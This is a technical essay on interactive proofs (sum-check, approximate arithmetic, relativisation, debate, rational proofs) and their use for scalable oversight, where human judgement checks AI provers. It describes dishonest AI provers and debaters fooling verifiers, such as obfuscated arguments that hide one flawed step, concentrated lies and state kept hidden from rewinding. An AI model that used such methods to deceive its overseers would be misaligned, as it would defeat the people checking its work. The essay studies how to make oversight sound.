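Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a hypothesis from 1990 is still plausible. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1-ε)) for any constant ε above zero. If the hypothesis is true, the honest prover's running time will stay close to exponential even with future algorithms.

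The prover has to count exactly even when the claim is only that a formula has no satisfying assignments. For example, "x and not x" becomes X(1 - X), which is 0 at both 0 and 1 because the formula is never true. But if the random point is 10, the next claim is about the value -90, which is 11 modulo 101. For a formula with many variables, the corresponding value is a sum over exponentially many terms, and the prover can't work it out just from knowing that the formula is unsatisfiable. Lund and colleagues asked whether unsatisfiability has an interactive proof whose prover only needs to answer questions about satisfiability. Such a prover could estimate counts to within a small percentage, but sum-check needs exact values. Georgetown University's lecture still lists a version of the question as open.

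The protocol adds little to the time needed to compute the sum. In an experiment that the lecture reports, multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices took 2.17 seconds. Proving the result with a version of sum-check took the prover another 0.03 seconds, and the verifier needed 0.09 seconds. Cryptographers now use sum-check widely to prove that computers have run programs correctly. The sums in those proofs are small enough to compute, but *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) still describes the prover's work as the bottleneck.

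### Honest rounding and dishonest claims

The proof that sum-check works relies on the verifier testing whether two numbers are equal, so the protocol treats a rounding error like any other false claim. Suppose an honest prover keeps only the first 16 digits of a 31-digit count. If it sends the rounded count with the true summary, the two don't match and the verifier rejects immediately. If it adjusts the summary to match, it is in the same position as the prover who claimed 5, and the verifier will almost certainly reject it at the end.

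The verifier cannot simply allow small differences, because a finite field has no useful notion of "small" that the protocol's steps preserve. Evaluating a polynomial at a random point exposes small lies, but it can also turn an honest prover's small mistake into a large one. Suppose that the arithmetic is modulo 101 and an honest prover gets one coefficient wrong by 1, sending 3X + 1 instead of 2X + 1. The error is 10 at X = 10 and 50 at X = 50, which is the largest possible distance between two numbers modulo 101. Division can also make a small error large, since half of 1 is 51.

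One solution is to make rounding part of the computation. *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* (Chen, Cheon and colleagues, 2019) notes that earlier systems could verify that 1.11 × 2.22 = 2.4642 but not that the product rounds to 2.46. Its method expresses the rounding rule as a small arithmetic circuit and verifies that circuit exactly. This keeps the numbers short, but the prover must round exactly as the rule specifies. Ordinary hardware often can't guarantee this, because the result of a long floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, and graphics processors may change that order between runs.

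### Sum-check with approximate arithmetic

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the checks themselves. Its protocol works with real or complex numbers, where distance has its usual meaning. The verifier accepts a summary if its values add up to the claimed sum to within a tolerance δ, which halves in each round. An honest prover whose claim is within about δ of the truth always passes, provided that it calculates precisely enough, and a claim that is wrong by more than some larger amount Δ probably fails. Claims in between may pass or fail, so the protocol answers a gapped question about the claimed sum.

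The difficulty is how large Δ has to be. In a finite field, a dishonest prover either hits a root of the difference polynomial or doesn't. With real numbers it can reduce its error a little at a time. Suppose the claim is wrong by Δ and the random points come from the interval between 0 and 1. The prover can add

(Δ/2)(2X - 1)²

to the true summary. This is Δ/2 at both 0 and 1, so the sum comes out as the prover needs, but it is smaller everywhere in between. At a random point it is typically about a seventh of Δ/2. The halving gains the prover nothing, because the tolerance halves too, but the factor of seven accumulates. After 30 rounds the error has typically shrunk by a factor of about 10^26 relative to the tolerance. A claim that was wrong by 10^25 times the original tolerance would pass more often than not.

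Bitan and colleagues prove that no prover can do very much better. They use the Remez inequality, a theorem from approximation theory which implies that a polynomial of low degree cannot be tiny on a large part of an interval if it is large somewhere in that interval. A similar inequality holds on the unit circle in the complex plane, where their bounds are stronger. For a polynomial in v variables with degree at most d in each, and random points from a set of size |S| on that circle, a claim that is wrong by more than Δ passes with probability at most

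vd/|S| + 2^v × ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c)

where c is roughly 2d. The first term is the error of ordinary sum-check. The second is the price of the tolerance, and it forces Δ/δ to grow exponentially with vd. Bitan and colleagues work out one case in detail, a sum of 2^30 terms with d = 2. To reject false claims at least half of the time, Δ has to be about 2^111 times δ.

The number of extra digits is the logarithm of this ratio, so it grows only in proportion to vd, and the protocol can in principle handle exponentially small margins. By the paper's formula, 24 random points and a tolerance of one four-millionth are enough to tell 4 from 5 in the running example. A formula with 30 variables, each occurring twice, would need a tolerance of about 2^-111, and the honest prover would have to calculate with roughly 30 binary digits beyond that. Approximate arithmetic therefore needs longer numbers for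 exact counts than ordinary sum-check, which does the same job with whole numbers of about 31 binary digits.

The protocol also does not help a prover that knows the count only roughly. A formula with 30 variables has at most 2^30 satisfying assignments, so Δ has to be below 2^30 for the claim to be informative. The tolerance then has to be below 2^-81, and a prover whose count is that accurate knows it exactly. The prover needs this accuracy even if the verifier only wants to know the probability to within 10%, which the verifier could estimate from a few dozen samples without a prover. The protocol is useful for checking large numerical calculations that the prover has carried out in full but with floating-point numbers. Bitan and colleagues give the example of proving that two data sets held by different hospitals are uncorrelated, without either hospital having to send its data.

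*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extends this approach from single sums to whole arithmetic circuits. It builds on a 2008 protocol by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum that starts with a claim about a circuit's output and uses sum-check to reduce it, layer by layer, to a claim about the input. Because the prover and verifier both round, a dishonest prover could exploit the tolerance at every layer. Das and colleagues therefore set the tolerances in reverse order, starting from the input, so that a large error in the output almost certainly leaves an error above the tolerance at every later step. If the circuit's size and the size of its values are fixed, the number of digits needed grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth.

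The honest prover runs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit, which is manageable for many numerical calculations. But a circuit that counts satisfying assignments by trying them all has about 2^n gates for n variables, so with a hundred variables the prover needs at least 10^30 steps.

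## Why these proofs fail when the computation consults human judgement

Even a prover with unlimited time can't use sum-check if part of the computation is a person's judgement, because the verifier has to carry out the last step alone and that step no longer makes sense. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of an AI system that learns to write long legal contracts. Somebody has to judge whether each passage is right, but having a person read a whole contract carefully would be unreasonably expensive for one training label.

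We can again model the person as an oracle, which here takes a description of a case in bits and returns yes or no. The prover and the verifier can both ask it about any case. Unlike a real person, it always gives the same answer to the same question.

### A question nobody can ask

Suppose a person's judgement J replaces the second bracket of the running example:

(x1 or x2) and J(x2, x3)

Suppose also that J is no when x2 is true and x3 is false, and yes in the other three cases. J then agrees with "not x2 or x3", and the count is still 4. In the earlier exchange, the verifier finished by computing g(10, 3, 2) = (-17)(4). It can still get -17 from "x1 or x2", but it got the factor 4 by putting x2 = 3 and x3 = 2 into the formula for the second bracket, which it no longer has. It can't ask the person for this value either, because the person can only judge cases in which x2 and x3 are each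 true or false.

Mathematically, the missing value exists. Only one polynomial with degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with J on the four real cases, and its value at (3, 2) is

2J(0,0) - 4J(0,1) - 3J(1,0) + 6J(1,1) = 4

But every answer has a non-zero weight, so the verifier needs all four. If a case takes 30 bits to describe, the verifier needs about a billion answers. It also can't trust the prover to supply the value. The prover who falsely claimed a count of 5 ended up committed to 53 instead of 33. It can now avoid detection by saying that the missing value is 86, since -17 × 86 is 53 modulo 101.

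### Oracles without interactive proofs

To rule out other protocols, complexity theorists ask whether a result relativises, meaning that it remains true when every party has the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Fortnow and Sipser's 1988 oracle, which concerns coNP (the class of problems whose complements are in NP), shows that no protocol can do everything sum-check does and also relativise.

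Suppose a prover claims that the person would answer no in all of 2^30 cases, which a single yes would refute. The verifier asks at most 1,000 questions and, if the claim is true, accepts it with probability at least 2/3. On average, it asks about any given case with probability below one in a million, so the probability must be that low for at least one case. If the person's answer in that case were changed to yes, the claim would be false, but a dishonest prover could send exactly the messages that the honest prover would have sent before the change. The verifier would notice only if it asked about the changed case, so it would still accept with probability above 0.66. Fortnow and Sipser's oracle uses this construction against every possible verifier.

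Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that such oracles are typical. If a fair coin decides every answer, coNP lacks interactive proofs with probability 1. A random oracle nearly always says yes somewhere, so they needed a different claim. They marked out 2^(n/2) blocks of n/2 cases each and used the claim that no block consists entirely of yeses. This claim is true for about 37% of random oracles, and exactly one block violates it for about another 37%. Changing every answer in one block to yes makes a true claim false, and the verifier would hardly ever check enough of that block to notice. Any given verifier is therefore wrong for more than a third of random oracles at each large enough n, and the chance that it is right for every n is zero. The results also hold for several cooperating provers who can't talk to each other.

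PP contains coNP relative to every oracle, because the constructions with "z or φ" and the selector use φ only as a black box. They still work when evaluating φ involves asking a person. So PP has no interactive proofs relative to these oracles, and a single prover can't in general convince a verifier of the exact number of cases in which a person would say yes. Most results in complexity theory do relativise. A few years after the discovery of sum-check, Fortnow found that everything proved since the first oracle constructions of 1975, including Toda's theorem, relativised, apart from some results on interactive proofs.

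### What a gap can rescue

The set lower bound protocol relativises, because its verifier only has to recognise members of a set, which it can do by asking the person about real cases. If the prover claims that the person would say yes in at least 2^40 cases, and the alternative is at most 2^39, the 590 rounds described earlier need at most 590 answers from the person. But no protocol can prove in general that the person would say yes in at most 2^39 out of 2^100 cases, since another 2^39 yeses are easy to hide among cases the verifier almost never asks about.

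The obstacle for exact claims also concerns a gap, this time in the verifier's acceptance probability. Chang and colleagues studied a weaker kind of interactive proof, in which the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2. They proved that these proofs cover exactly PSPACE relative to every oracle. To prove that a computation leads from one state to another in 2^q steps, the prover states what the memory contains halfway through, and the verifier flips a coin to decide which half to examine. After q rounds a single step is left, and the verifier checks it, asking the oracle if necessary. If the prover's claim is false, at least one half is false in each round, so the verifier is only guaranteed to catch the lie with probability 2^-q. The counting protocol in which the verifier challenges a random half has the same weakness.

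So an exponentially small gap is available relative to every oracle, and the algebra in sum-check makes it large. In *Affine Relativization*, Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017) argue that this "gap amplification" is the real content of the theorem that interactive proofs cover PSPACE. Fortnow showed that the algebra works for any oracle that also answers consistently at field elements. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson later called this more limited robustness "algebrisation". It helps when the oracle is a database, because a computer can calculate the extra values from the entries, but nobody can calculate such values for a person's judgements.

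### The relativisation heuristic

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute concludes from this that, in general, an interactive proof result has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety, and Chen and colleagues quote this rule. We can ask people questions, but we can't write their judgement as a circuit and evaluate it at field elements.

The rule is a heuristic, and the team allows that somebody may find a use for a non-relativising result. This would be welcome, because non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule applies only where the verifier depends on something as opaque as human judgement. If an ordinary program can do the checking, the algebraic methods are available again. Relativising is also not enough by itself. An oracle that everybody can query represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the machines' own intuition, which can leave an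 honest debater unable to find the flaw in an opponent's argument.

Proofs with two competing provers still work when the computation consults human judgement. A standard complete problem for PSPACE is to decide whether a statement such as "there is an x1 such that for all x2 there is an x3 such that φ" is true. One debater chooses the values for "there is" and the other chooses the values for "for all". The first debater has a winning strategy exactly when the statement is true. At the end the judge evaluates φ on the actual values the debaters chose, which the judge can do even if φ includes questions to a person.

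The counting debate has the same advantage. If Alice claims that the formula with J has five satisfying assignments, Bob can force her to claim that it holds when x1 is false, x2 is true and x3 is false. The judge asks the person about that one case, and the person says no. This works only if Bob is honest and knows which half to challenge. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and that this may not be realistic.

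### One prover and a computation that tolerates errors

They therefore asked what a single prover could do if the computation met some extra condition. Some condition is necessary even for computations of manageable size. For example, if the computation determines whether an odd number of a million judgements are yes, changing any one judgement changes the answer, so the verifier has to check them all.

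Their main condition is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. Later questions that depend on a changed answer may change too. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and an output that depends on every answer would not mean much.

Their most efficient protocol has three steps:

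1. The prover runs the whole computation and commits to the list of questions and answers. It does this by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint that lets it reveal any entry later but not alter it.
2. The prover shows that the computation, if given these answers, asks these questions and accepts. This claim no longer involves an oracle, so a standard protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 can prove it with very little communication.
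3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the person.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the verifier misses all of them with probability at most (1 - ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. If fewer are false, the output is still right because the computation is robust. With ε = 0.01, the person answers 200 questions, even if the computation uses a million answers. The protocol is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography.

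Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against provers with unlimited computation. These need about 1/ε questions if no question depends on an earlier answer. If the questions come in d successive levels, they need about d/ε, because the prover must also show that it asked the right questions at each level. The prover must send a checksum of every level at the start, so that it can't later choose between several nearly correct lists. The verifier's running time is now roughly proportional to the product of ε, the total number of questions and the depth of the circuit, so the protocols reduce human effort more than they reduce computation.

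A separate protocol drops robustness and needs only one query to the oracle, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial evaluated at field elements, so a person cannot serve as the oracle. For a database, counting only the single query also leaves out the work of computing the answer, which at a typical field element depends on every entry.

The results on robust computations hold for every oracle, so they are consistent with the heuristic. But they weaken a conclusion people might draw from it, that a human verifier always needs two competing provers. The low-degree protocol is an exception of the kind the heuristic allows.

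### Robustness is a margin

If the computation is a majority vote over a person's answers, its robustness is the margin of the vote, ε. A prover then reduces the number of answers needed to settle a gapped question, but doesn't remove the need for the gap. At a margin of 0.01, sampling without a prover takes 23,026 answers for a 1% chance of error. If a prover has committed to all the answers, a false majority requires at least 1% of them to be false, and 459 random checks are enough to find a false one with probability 99%. With a prover, the number of questions grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

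*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do without the cryptography. Whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later. The verifier restores the prover to the same saved state before each query, so the prover can't adapt an answer to the other queries. This has the same effect as a commitment, even against a prover with unlimited computation, but it fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset. The protocol also requires robustness only on the input in question, which matters for votes because few voting rules have a clear winner on every possible input.

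Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. The computation ran the classifier on up to 2^26 random six-pixel views of an image and took the majority answer. The verifier needed 74 to 80 queries in the median case, with a chance of error below 2^-40, while the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly. But the test was easy because they had selected images with a clear majority, and the median robustness was about 0.31. By the sampling formula, a verifier with no prover would need about 145 queries at that margin. The protocol should help more with longer computations, where sampling a few answers doesn't reveal the output.

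Chen and colleagues' example shows how hard the robustness requirement can be to meet. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 passages are, and one passage is bad. The prover then needs to falsify only one answer, and 200 random checks would find the lie about a fifth of the time. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority. That protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its lies on one passage. If ten people judge each passage, falsifying about five of the 10,000 answers is enough to change the verdict. The computation is then only about 0.0005-robust, and the protocol needs some 4,000 answers, four times as many as it would take to ask one person about every passage.

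The honest prover also needs the person's answers. In the model it can query the oracle without limit, but a real AI system would have to predict most of the judgements. If 1% of its predictions were wrong, 200 checks would expose at least one error about 87% of the time, and the verifier would then reject an honest prover. A version that tolerated a few mismatches would avoid this, but the computation would have to be robust enough for the verifier to distinguish honest errors from dishonest ones.

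The bad passage is not a problem in a debate if the opponent knows where it is, because the opponent can point to it and the judge can ask the person one question.

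## Debating an exact count with bounded debaters

Sum-check needs a finite field because its verifier has to find the prover's lie without help. In the earlier counting debate, Bob finds the lie, so whole numbers are enough.

### The halving debate

In that debate, Alice splits her claimed count into two counts, one for each value of the next variable. Bob picks the one he says is wrong, and they repeat this until a single assignment is left for the judge to check.

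When Alice falsely claimed five satisfying assignments for the running example, (x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3), she put the error in the half with x1 false. Suppose she instead puts it in the half with x1 true, saying 1 and 4 when the correct numbers are 1 and 3. Bob must pick the second half, because her claim about the first is true and she could defend it honestly. With x1 true, the correct numbers are 2 for x2 false and 1 for x2 true. Alice says 2 and 2, and Bob again picks the second. She now has to claim that the formula holds for both values of x3, so Bob picks x3 false. The judge tries x1 and x2 true with x3 false, finds that "not x2 or x3" fails, and rules for Bob.

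If Alice's claim is true and she splits it correctly, every later claim is true, and she wins whatever Bob does. If her claim is false, Bob can win by picking a false half each time, provided he can count. So with unbounded debaters, the debate always settles exact threshold questions correctly, whereas sum-check has a tiny chance of error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate applies the same idea to computations in general, but Bob, rather than a coin flip, decides which half of the computation to examine. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debaters need time proportional to T log T. A laptop that counts by trying every assignment could therefore play either side of a debate about 20 variables, but no computer could for 100.

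### How little the judge has to read

Even then, the judge does little of the work. With 100 variables, Alice's numbers total about 10,000 bits, but the judge can decide the debate by reading 20 bits in all. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that a judge has to read to decide it correctly.

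They keep this number low by cross-examination. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that carries out the judge's checks. Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the output gate if its value shows that he has won. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's value and the values of its two inputs, which takes log2 s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. In the halving debate, the circuit checks Alice's additions, follows Bob's choices and evaluates the formula at the end. For 100 variables and a formula of size 1,000, it needs fewer than 2^17 gates, which gives the figure of 20.

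For an input of n bits, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide by debate exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the input's length, so it includes exact threshold questions. No judge can read far fewer bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most about 2^k positions across all possible debates, and these must include every input bit, so k is at least about log2 n. Letting the judge flip coins lowers this bound by only three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of about 20 bits for a million-bit input, but that is the lower bound. Their method would need 43 bits if the judge's checks took 10^12 gates.

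Cross-examination is easy for the debaters as well, since each can redo the judge's checks in polynomial time. Only the earlier moves are hard, because Alice has to find the right numbers and Bob has to find the wrong half. The paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and lists bounded debaters as an open problem.

### What bounded debaters can learn from samples

Suppose each debater can examine about a million assignments per move. By testing a million random assignments from one half, Bob can estimate the fraction that satisfy the formula to within about 0.0005. But if the formula has 100 variables and Alice's count is too high by one, the error changes the claimed fraction for a half by only 2^-99, or about 1.6 × 10^-30, so Bob can't tell from sampling which half contains the error. He can count exactly once 20 variables remain, but he will have a false claim to check then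 only if he guessed correctly in all of the first 80 rounds, which has probability 2^-80.

Alice would have to know the true count to lie this precisely, and for a typical hard formula she doesn't. Her numbers come from samples too, so they are off by something like 10^26 assignments, even if she is right that more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. When 20 variables remain, Bob counts both halves, finds a false count and wins. On such formulas the bounded debate rejects true answers, because an honest Alice can't supply the exact counts that the rules require.

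With a wide margin, she could win if the rules let her claim "at least" instead of "exactly". Suppose the true fraction is 0.6 and she only has to defend 0.5. She can claim a little less than her estimate for each half and still have her claims add up. Bob can exploit her sampling errors by picking the half that looks weaker, but over 100 rounds this typically gains him no more than about 0.03. If the true fraction is 0.4, Bob's own errors set him back no more than that, and he still reaches a false claim at the end. The gapped version of the debate therefore works for bounded debaters. The judge could answer the gapped question alone with 231 samples, so the debate is useful mainly when a person has to judge each assignment, because it needs only one such judgement instead of 231.

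### Lies that cost Alice nothing

For some formulas, Alice needs little computation to lie about the count by one. If a formula has exactly one satisfying assignment and Alice claims it has none, she can split her claim into 0 and 0 in every round without calculating anything.

Let M be the product of two large primes, and let the variables be the binary digits of a number y. A circuit accepts y if y divides M and 1 < y ≤ √M. (The judge can evaluate a circuit as easily as a formula.) Exactly one y qualifies, the smaller prime, but Alice claims that none does. Fixing the first digit restricts y to the lower or upper half of its range, so the halving debate becomes a search through smaller and smaller intervals. Bob knows that Alice is lying, because fast tests can show that M is not prime without revealing a factor. But to pick the right half each time, he needs the next digit of the factor.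 If he could always choose correctly, he could factor M, and nobody has published an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

In their 2020 post *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano used this example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some X and none above X. The honest debater can only reply that one of these claims must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated, meaning that both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can efficiently find it.

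They doubted that this argument would cause problems in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor is therefore weak evidence. They were more concerned about arguments without such an obvious weakness, and they gave a recipe for building them. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She then defends each assertion in the same way, with a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, of which exactly one is false, and all are about equally likely to be the false one.

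Bob can honestly say only that each step has about one chance in a thousand of being wrong. A critic of a long, sound proof could say the same. The judge can tell the two cases apart only by checking a large share of the steps, which the debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The human debates of 2020

Researchers had known for several years that best play in a debate might be computationally intractable. Barnes and Christiano added evidence that the problem also arises when people argue in ordinary language. In their experiments, human debaters argued about physics questions before judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The team repeatedly changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or exploiting ambiguous words, and most of these changes helped. They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which they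 could construct for every physics question they studied.

Honest arguments looked much the same. In two that they published, each already had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement over any single step was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on such a step, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. The judge faces something close to an exact threshold question but can only answer gapped ones.

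The post gives sample arguments but no win rates. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that the team had not tested this systematically. The debates therefore show that capable people can build such arguments, but not how often an equally capable opponent would fail to find the flaws.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if checking random steps would expose a wrong conclusion. The argument must either have few enough steps or be robust enough that its conclusion is right unless many steps are wrong. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a small example of an argument that isn't robust. Alice argues that most of 99 published papers support a claim, because 50 of them do. If one of the 50 is flawed, the majority flips, so Bob must check them all, which is feasible for 50 papers but not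 for 2^99 assignments. They also note that finding a flawed subproblem may take far more computation than creating it.

### Catching Alice with a planted answer

One idea for exposing obfuscation is to test whether Alice could know what she claims. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) models the debaters' learned heuristics as a second oracle, which can answer more questions than a person can but may return "I don't know". In an efficient debate, Alice would write a short argument in terms of these heuristics and expand only the step that Bob disputes. If the argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge, she writes about 2,000 steps instead of a million. She can cheat by giving definite answers to questions for which the second oracle returns "I don't know".

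In the factoring example, Bob could respond by multiplying two primes of his own. He then asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If she confidently says no when he knows that it does, he has caught her claiming knowledge she lacks.

The test requires Bob to produce questions that look like the disputed one and come with answers, but the post describes a case in which he can't. Some puzzles ask for an input that makes a cryptographic hash function, a deliberately scrambled calculation, give a rare kind of output. Making up such a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one. One commenter raised a simpler problem, that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". The person who replied conceded that this would count against Alice only if the two questions were provably similar in difficulty, and that nobody had a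 useful way to state that condition.

### Simulating both debaters

Better rules might avoid these failures, but there is a limit on what any rules can achieve. Suppose that some debate decides a problem, and that the judge and both honest strategies run in polynomial time. Then anyone who knows the two strategies can solve the problem alone in polynomial time, by running the honest yes-debater against the honest no-debater, applying the judge's rules, and reporting the winner's answer.

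If the right answer is yes, the honest yes-debater wins with probability at least 2/3 against every opponent, including the honest no-debater, and the same holds with the roles exchanged if the right answer is no. Simulating a debate between the two honest debaters therefore gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. The simulation takes polynomial time, so the problem is in BPP. If every problem in PP had a debate of this kind, PP would be contained in BPP and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

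When the judge consults a person, or the debaters share learned heuristics, the simulation must consult them too, and the problem is in BPP relative to those oracles. Giving everyone the same human judgements therefore doesn't remove the limit. Exactly counting the cases in which a person would say yes remains infeasible, and for some oracles provably no efficient algorithm can do it, because there may be a single yes among exponentially many cases.

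The simulation uses the gap in the judge's verdict. In the 2023 definition of doubly-efficient debate, the honest side's probability of winning must exceed 1/2 by a constant. One of the paper's protocols guarantees only 3/5, but repeating it and taking the majority verdict brings the probability as close to 1 as we like. If the advantage could shrink to 2^-n, the simulation would show only that the problem is in PP, which we already knew for exact threshold questions.

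Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, gives a version of this argument for a single prover. If the honest prover runs in polynomial time, an algorithm can simulate its conversation with the verifier, so the problem is in BPP. This also holds for protocols that are secure only against efficient cheating provers. With one prover, the simulation needs only one honest strategy, because no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim. In a debate, the judge may depend on an opponent to expose a lie, so both honest strategies must be efficient. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) applies the single-prover argument to unsatisfiability, where a polynomial-time honest prover would put NP in BPP.

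Barnes and Christiano gave a slightly more generous limit for debate, writing that if the debaters run in polynomial time, "we can only trust conclusions in MA". It is more generous because the honest yes-debater may start with a short piece of evidence that took a long time to find, such as the factors of a number. Anyone running the simulation needs that evidence too, and a problem is in MA if it becomes easy to decide once an untrusted party supplies the evidence. The 2023 paper comes close to this limit. Its protocols need only a fixed number of human judgements once the honest debater has the evidence, provided that small changes in those judgements have a limited effect on the result. But this doesn't help with exact counts in general, because by Toda's theorem the polynomial hierarchy would also collapse if MA contained PP.

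Debate can still be useful when the debaters are bounded. A trained model may be able to answer a question that its overseers can't, and they may have good reason not to take its word. The simulation shows that debate can't produce an answer that the models and the judge couldn't already compute together. But debate can give a model an incentive to report an answer it can compute, and let a person check that answer with much less work. Barnes and Christiano described their goal as learning anything that a model knows.

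### Guarantees that hold on average

The argument so far assumes that the honest side wins on every input. A weaker guarantee might cover most inputs from some distribution, such as the questions that come up in training. Simulating the debaters then gives an algorithm that is right on most of those inputs. This doesn't put PP in BPP, because the hard inputs may be rare. For example, if few formulas in the distribution have a probability within 0.01 of 1/2, sampling alone gets most of them right.

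Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, guarantees only on average that a dishonest first debater gains little. The honest second debater's strategy also depends on the first debater's, so no single pair of strategies can be run against each other on every input. But the guarantee that honesty is rewarded assumes that the first debater can already answer nearly all the questions that come up, including the original one, so running that debater alone would give the answer.

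For some input distributions, being right on most inputs is as hard as being right on all of them, as Richard Lipton showed for the permanent in 1991. Let A be an n-by-n matrix of zeros and ones, p a prime larger than n!, and R an n-by-n matrix of random numbers modulo p. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n. For t = 1, 2, ..., n + 1, each matrix A + tR on its own is uniformly random. If an algorithm errs on at most one in 3(n + 1) random matrices, then with probability at least 2/3 it gets all n + 1 permanents right. These determine the polynomial, whose value at t = 0 is the permanent of A. If a debate with efficient honest play established permanents of random matrices this reliably, simulating it would give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in PP.

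## Paying a prover for an accurate probability

An interactive proof has to work against a prover who may lie for any reason. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) assumes instead that the prover lies only when doing so increases its expected reward. The verifier pays a reward that depends on the prover's message and some coin flips, and the prover sends whichever message has the highest expected reward. If the right answer is the only one with the highest expected reward, the verifier can accept the prover's answer without checking it.

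### The Brier score

The reward comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 to score forecasts by their squared error. Suppose a program accepts with probability p and the prover reports q. The verifier runs the program once, sets b to 1 if it accepts and to 0 if it rejects, and pays

1 - (b - q)²

This is always between 0 and 1. Since b is 1 with probability p, the payment falls short of 1 by an average of

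p(1 - q)² + (1 - p)q² = (p - q)² + p(1 - p)

The prover can't affect the term p(1 - p), so reporting q instead of p lowers its average payment by (p - q)². Only reporting p maximizes that average. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Azar and Micali write the formula differently, but their payment is exactly twice this one.

The running example has four satisfying assignments out of eight. If the prover reports four, q is 1/2 and the prover earns 3/4 whether or not the random assignment satisfies the formula. If it reports five, q is 5/8 and the prover earns 55/64 when the assignment satisfies the formula and 39/64 when it doesn't. The average is 47/64, which is 1/64 less than 3/4. This loss is the square of the error in q, which is 1/8.

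Another strictly proper rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Scoring Rules* notes that this rule is called "log loss" in machine learning. Azar and Micali prefer Brier's rule because the logarithm has no lower limit. A prover who reported 0 and then saw the program accept would owe an infinite amount.

### One message, with or without an oracle

To answer a PP question, the verifier only has to compare q with 1/2. The proof is one message containing the count, and the prover does no work beyond counting. By Toda's theorem, one exact count is enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so these problems also have one-message rational proofs. Sum-check needs many rounds for the same task. The rational verifier needs only one message because it relies on the prover to maximize its payment, which leaves it with no protection against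 a prover who is willing to lose money.

The rational proof also needs no finite field, since the verifier evaluates the formula only on an actual true/false assignment. If a person's judgement J(x2, x3) replaces the second bracket of the running example, the verifier asks the person about one actual case. The proof therefore works relative to every oracle, including those for which coNP has no interactive proofs. The rational verifier is as likely as any other to miss a single yes among 2^30 cases, but a prover who knows about the yes earns more on average by reporting a count of one than a count of zero, though only by 2^-60.

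With any fixed number of rounds, rational proofs cover the counting hierarchy, which is like the polynomial hierarchy but with "for more than half" in place of "there is" and "for all". With polynomially many rounds, they cover PSPACE, as ordinary interactive proofs do. When there are several rounds, a prover might give a wrong answer early to earn more later. Azar and Micali prevent this by keeping the total of all later payments below the smallest loss an earlier lie can cause. For counts over 100 variables, a lie in the first answer may cost the prover only 2^-200, so the second answer can earn at most about 2^-200, and miscounting by one assignment in that answer costs about 2^-400.

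### What the last digit is worth

If p is 0.6, reporting 1/2 lowers the prover's expected payment by 0.01 of the maximum. If p is 1/2 + 2^-100, reporting 1/2 lowers it by only 2^-200 of the maximum, or about 6 × 10^-61. Even with a maximum payment of 100 trillion dollars, roughly the world's annual output, the expected loss would be about 6 × 10^-47 dollars.

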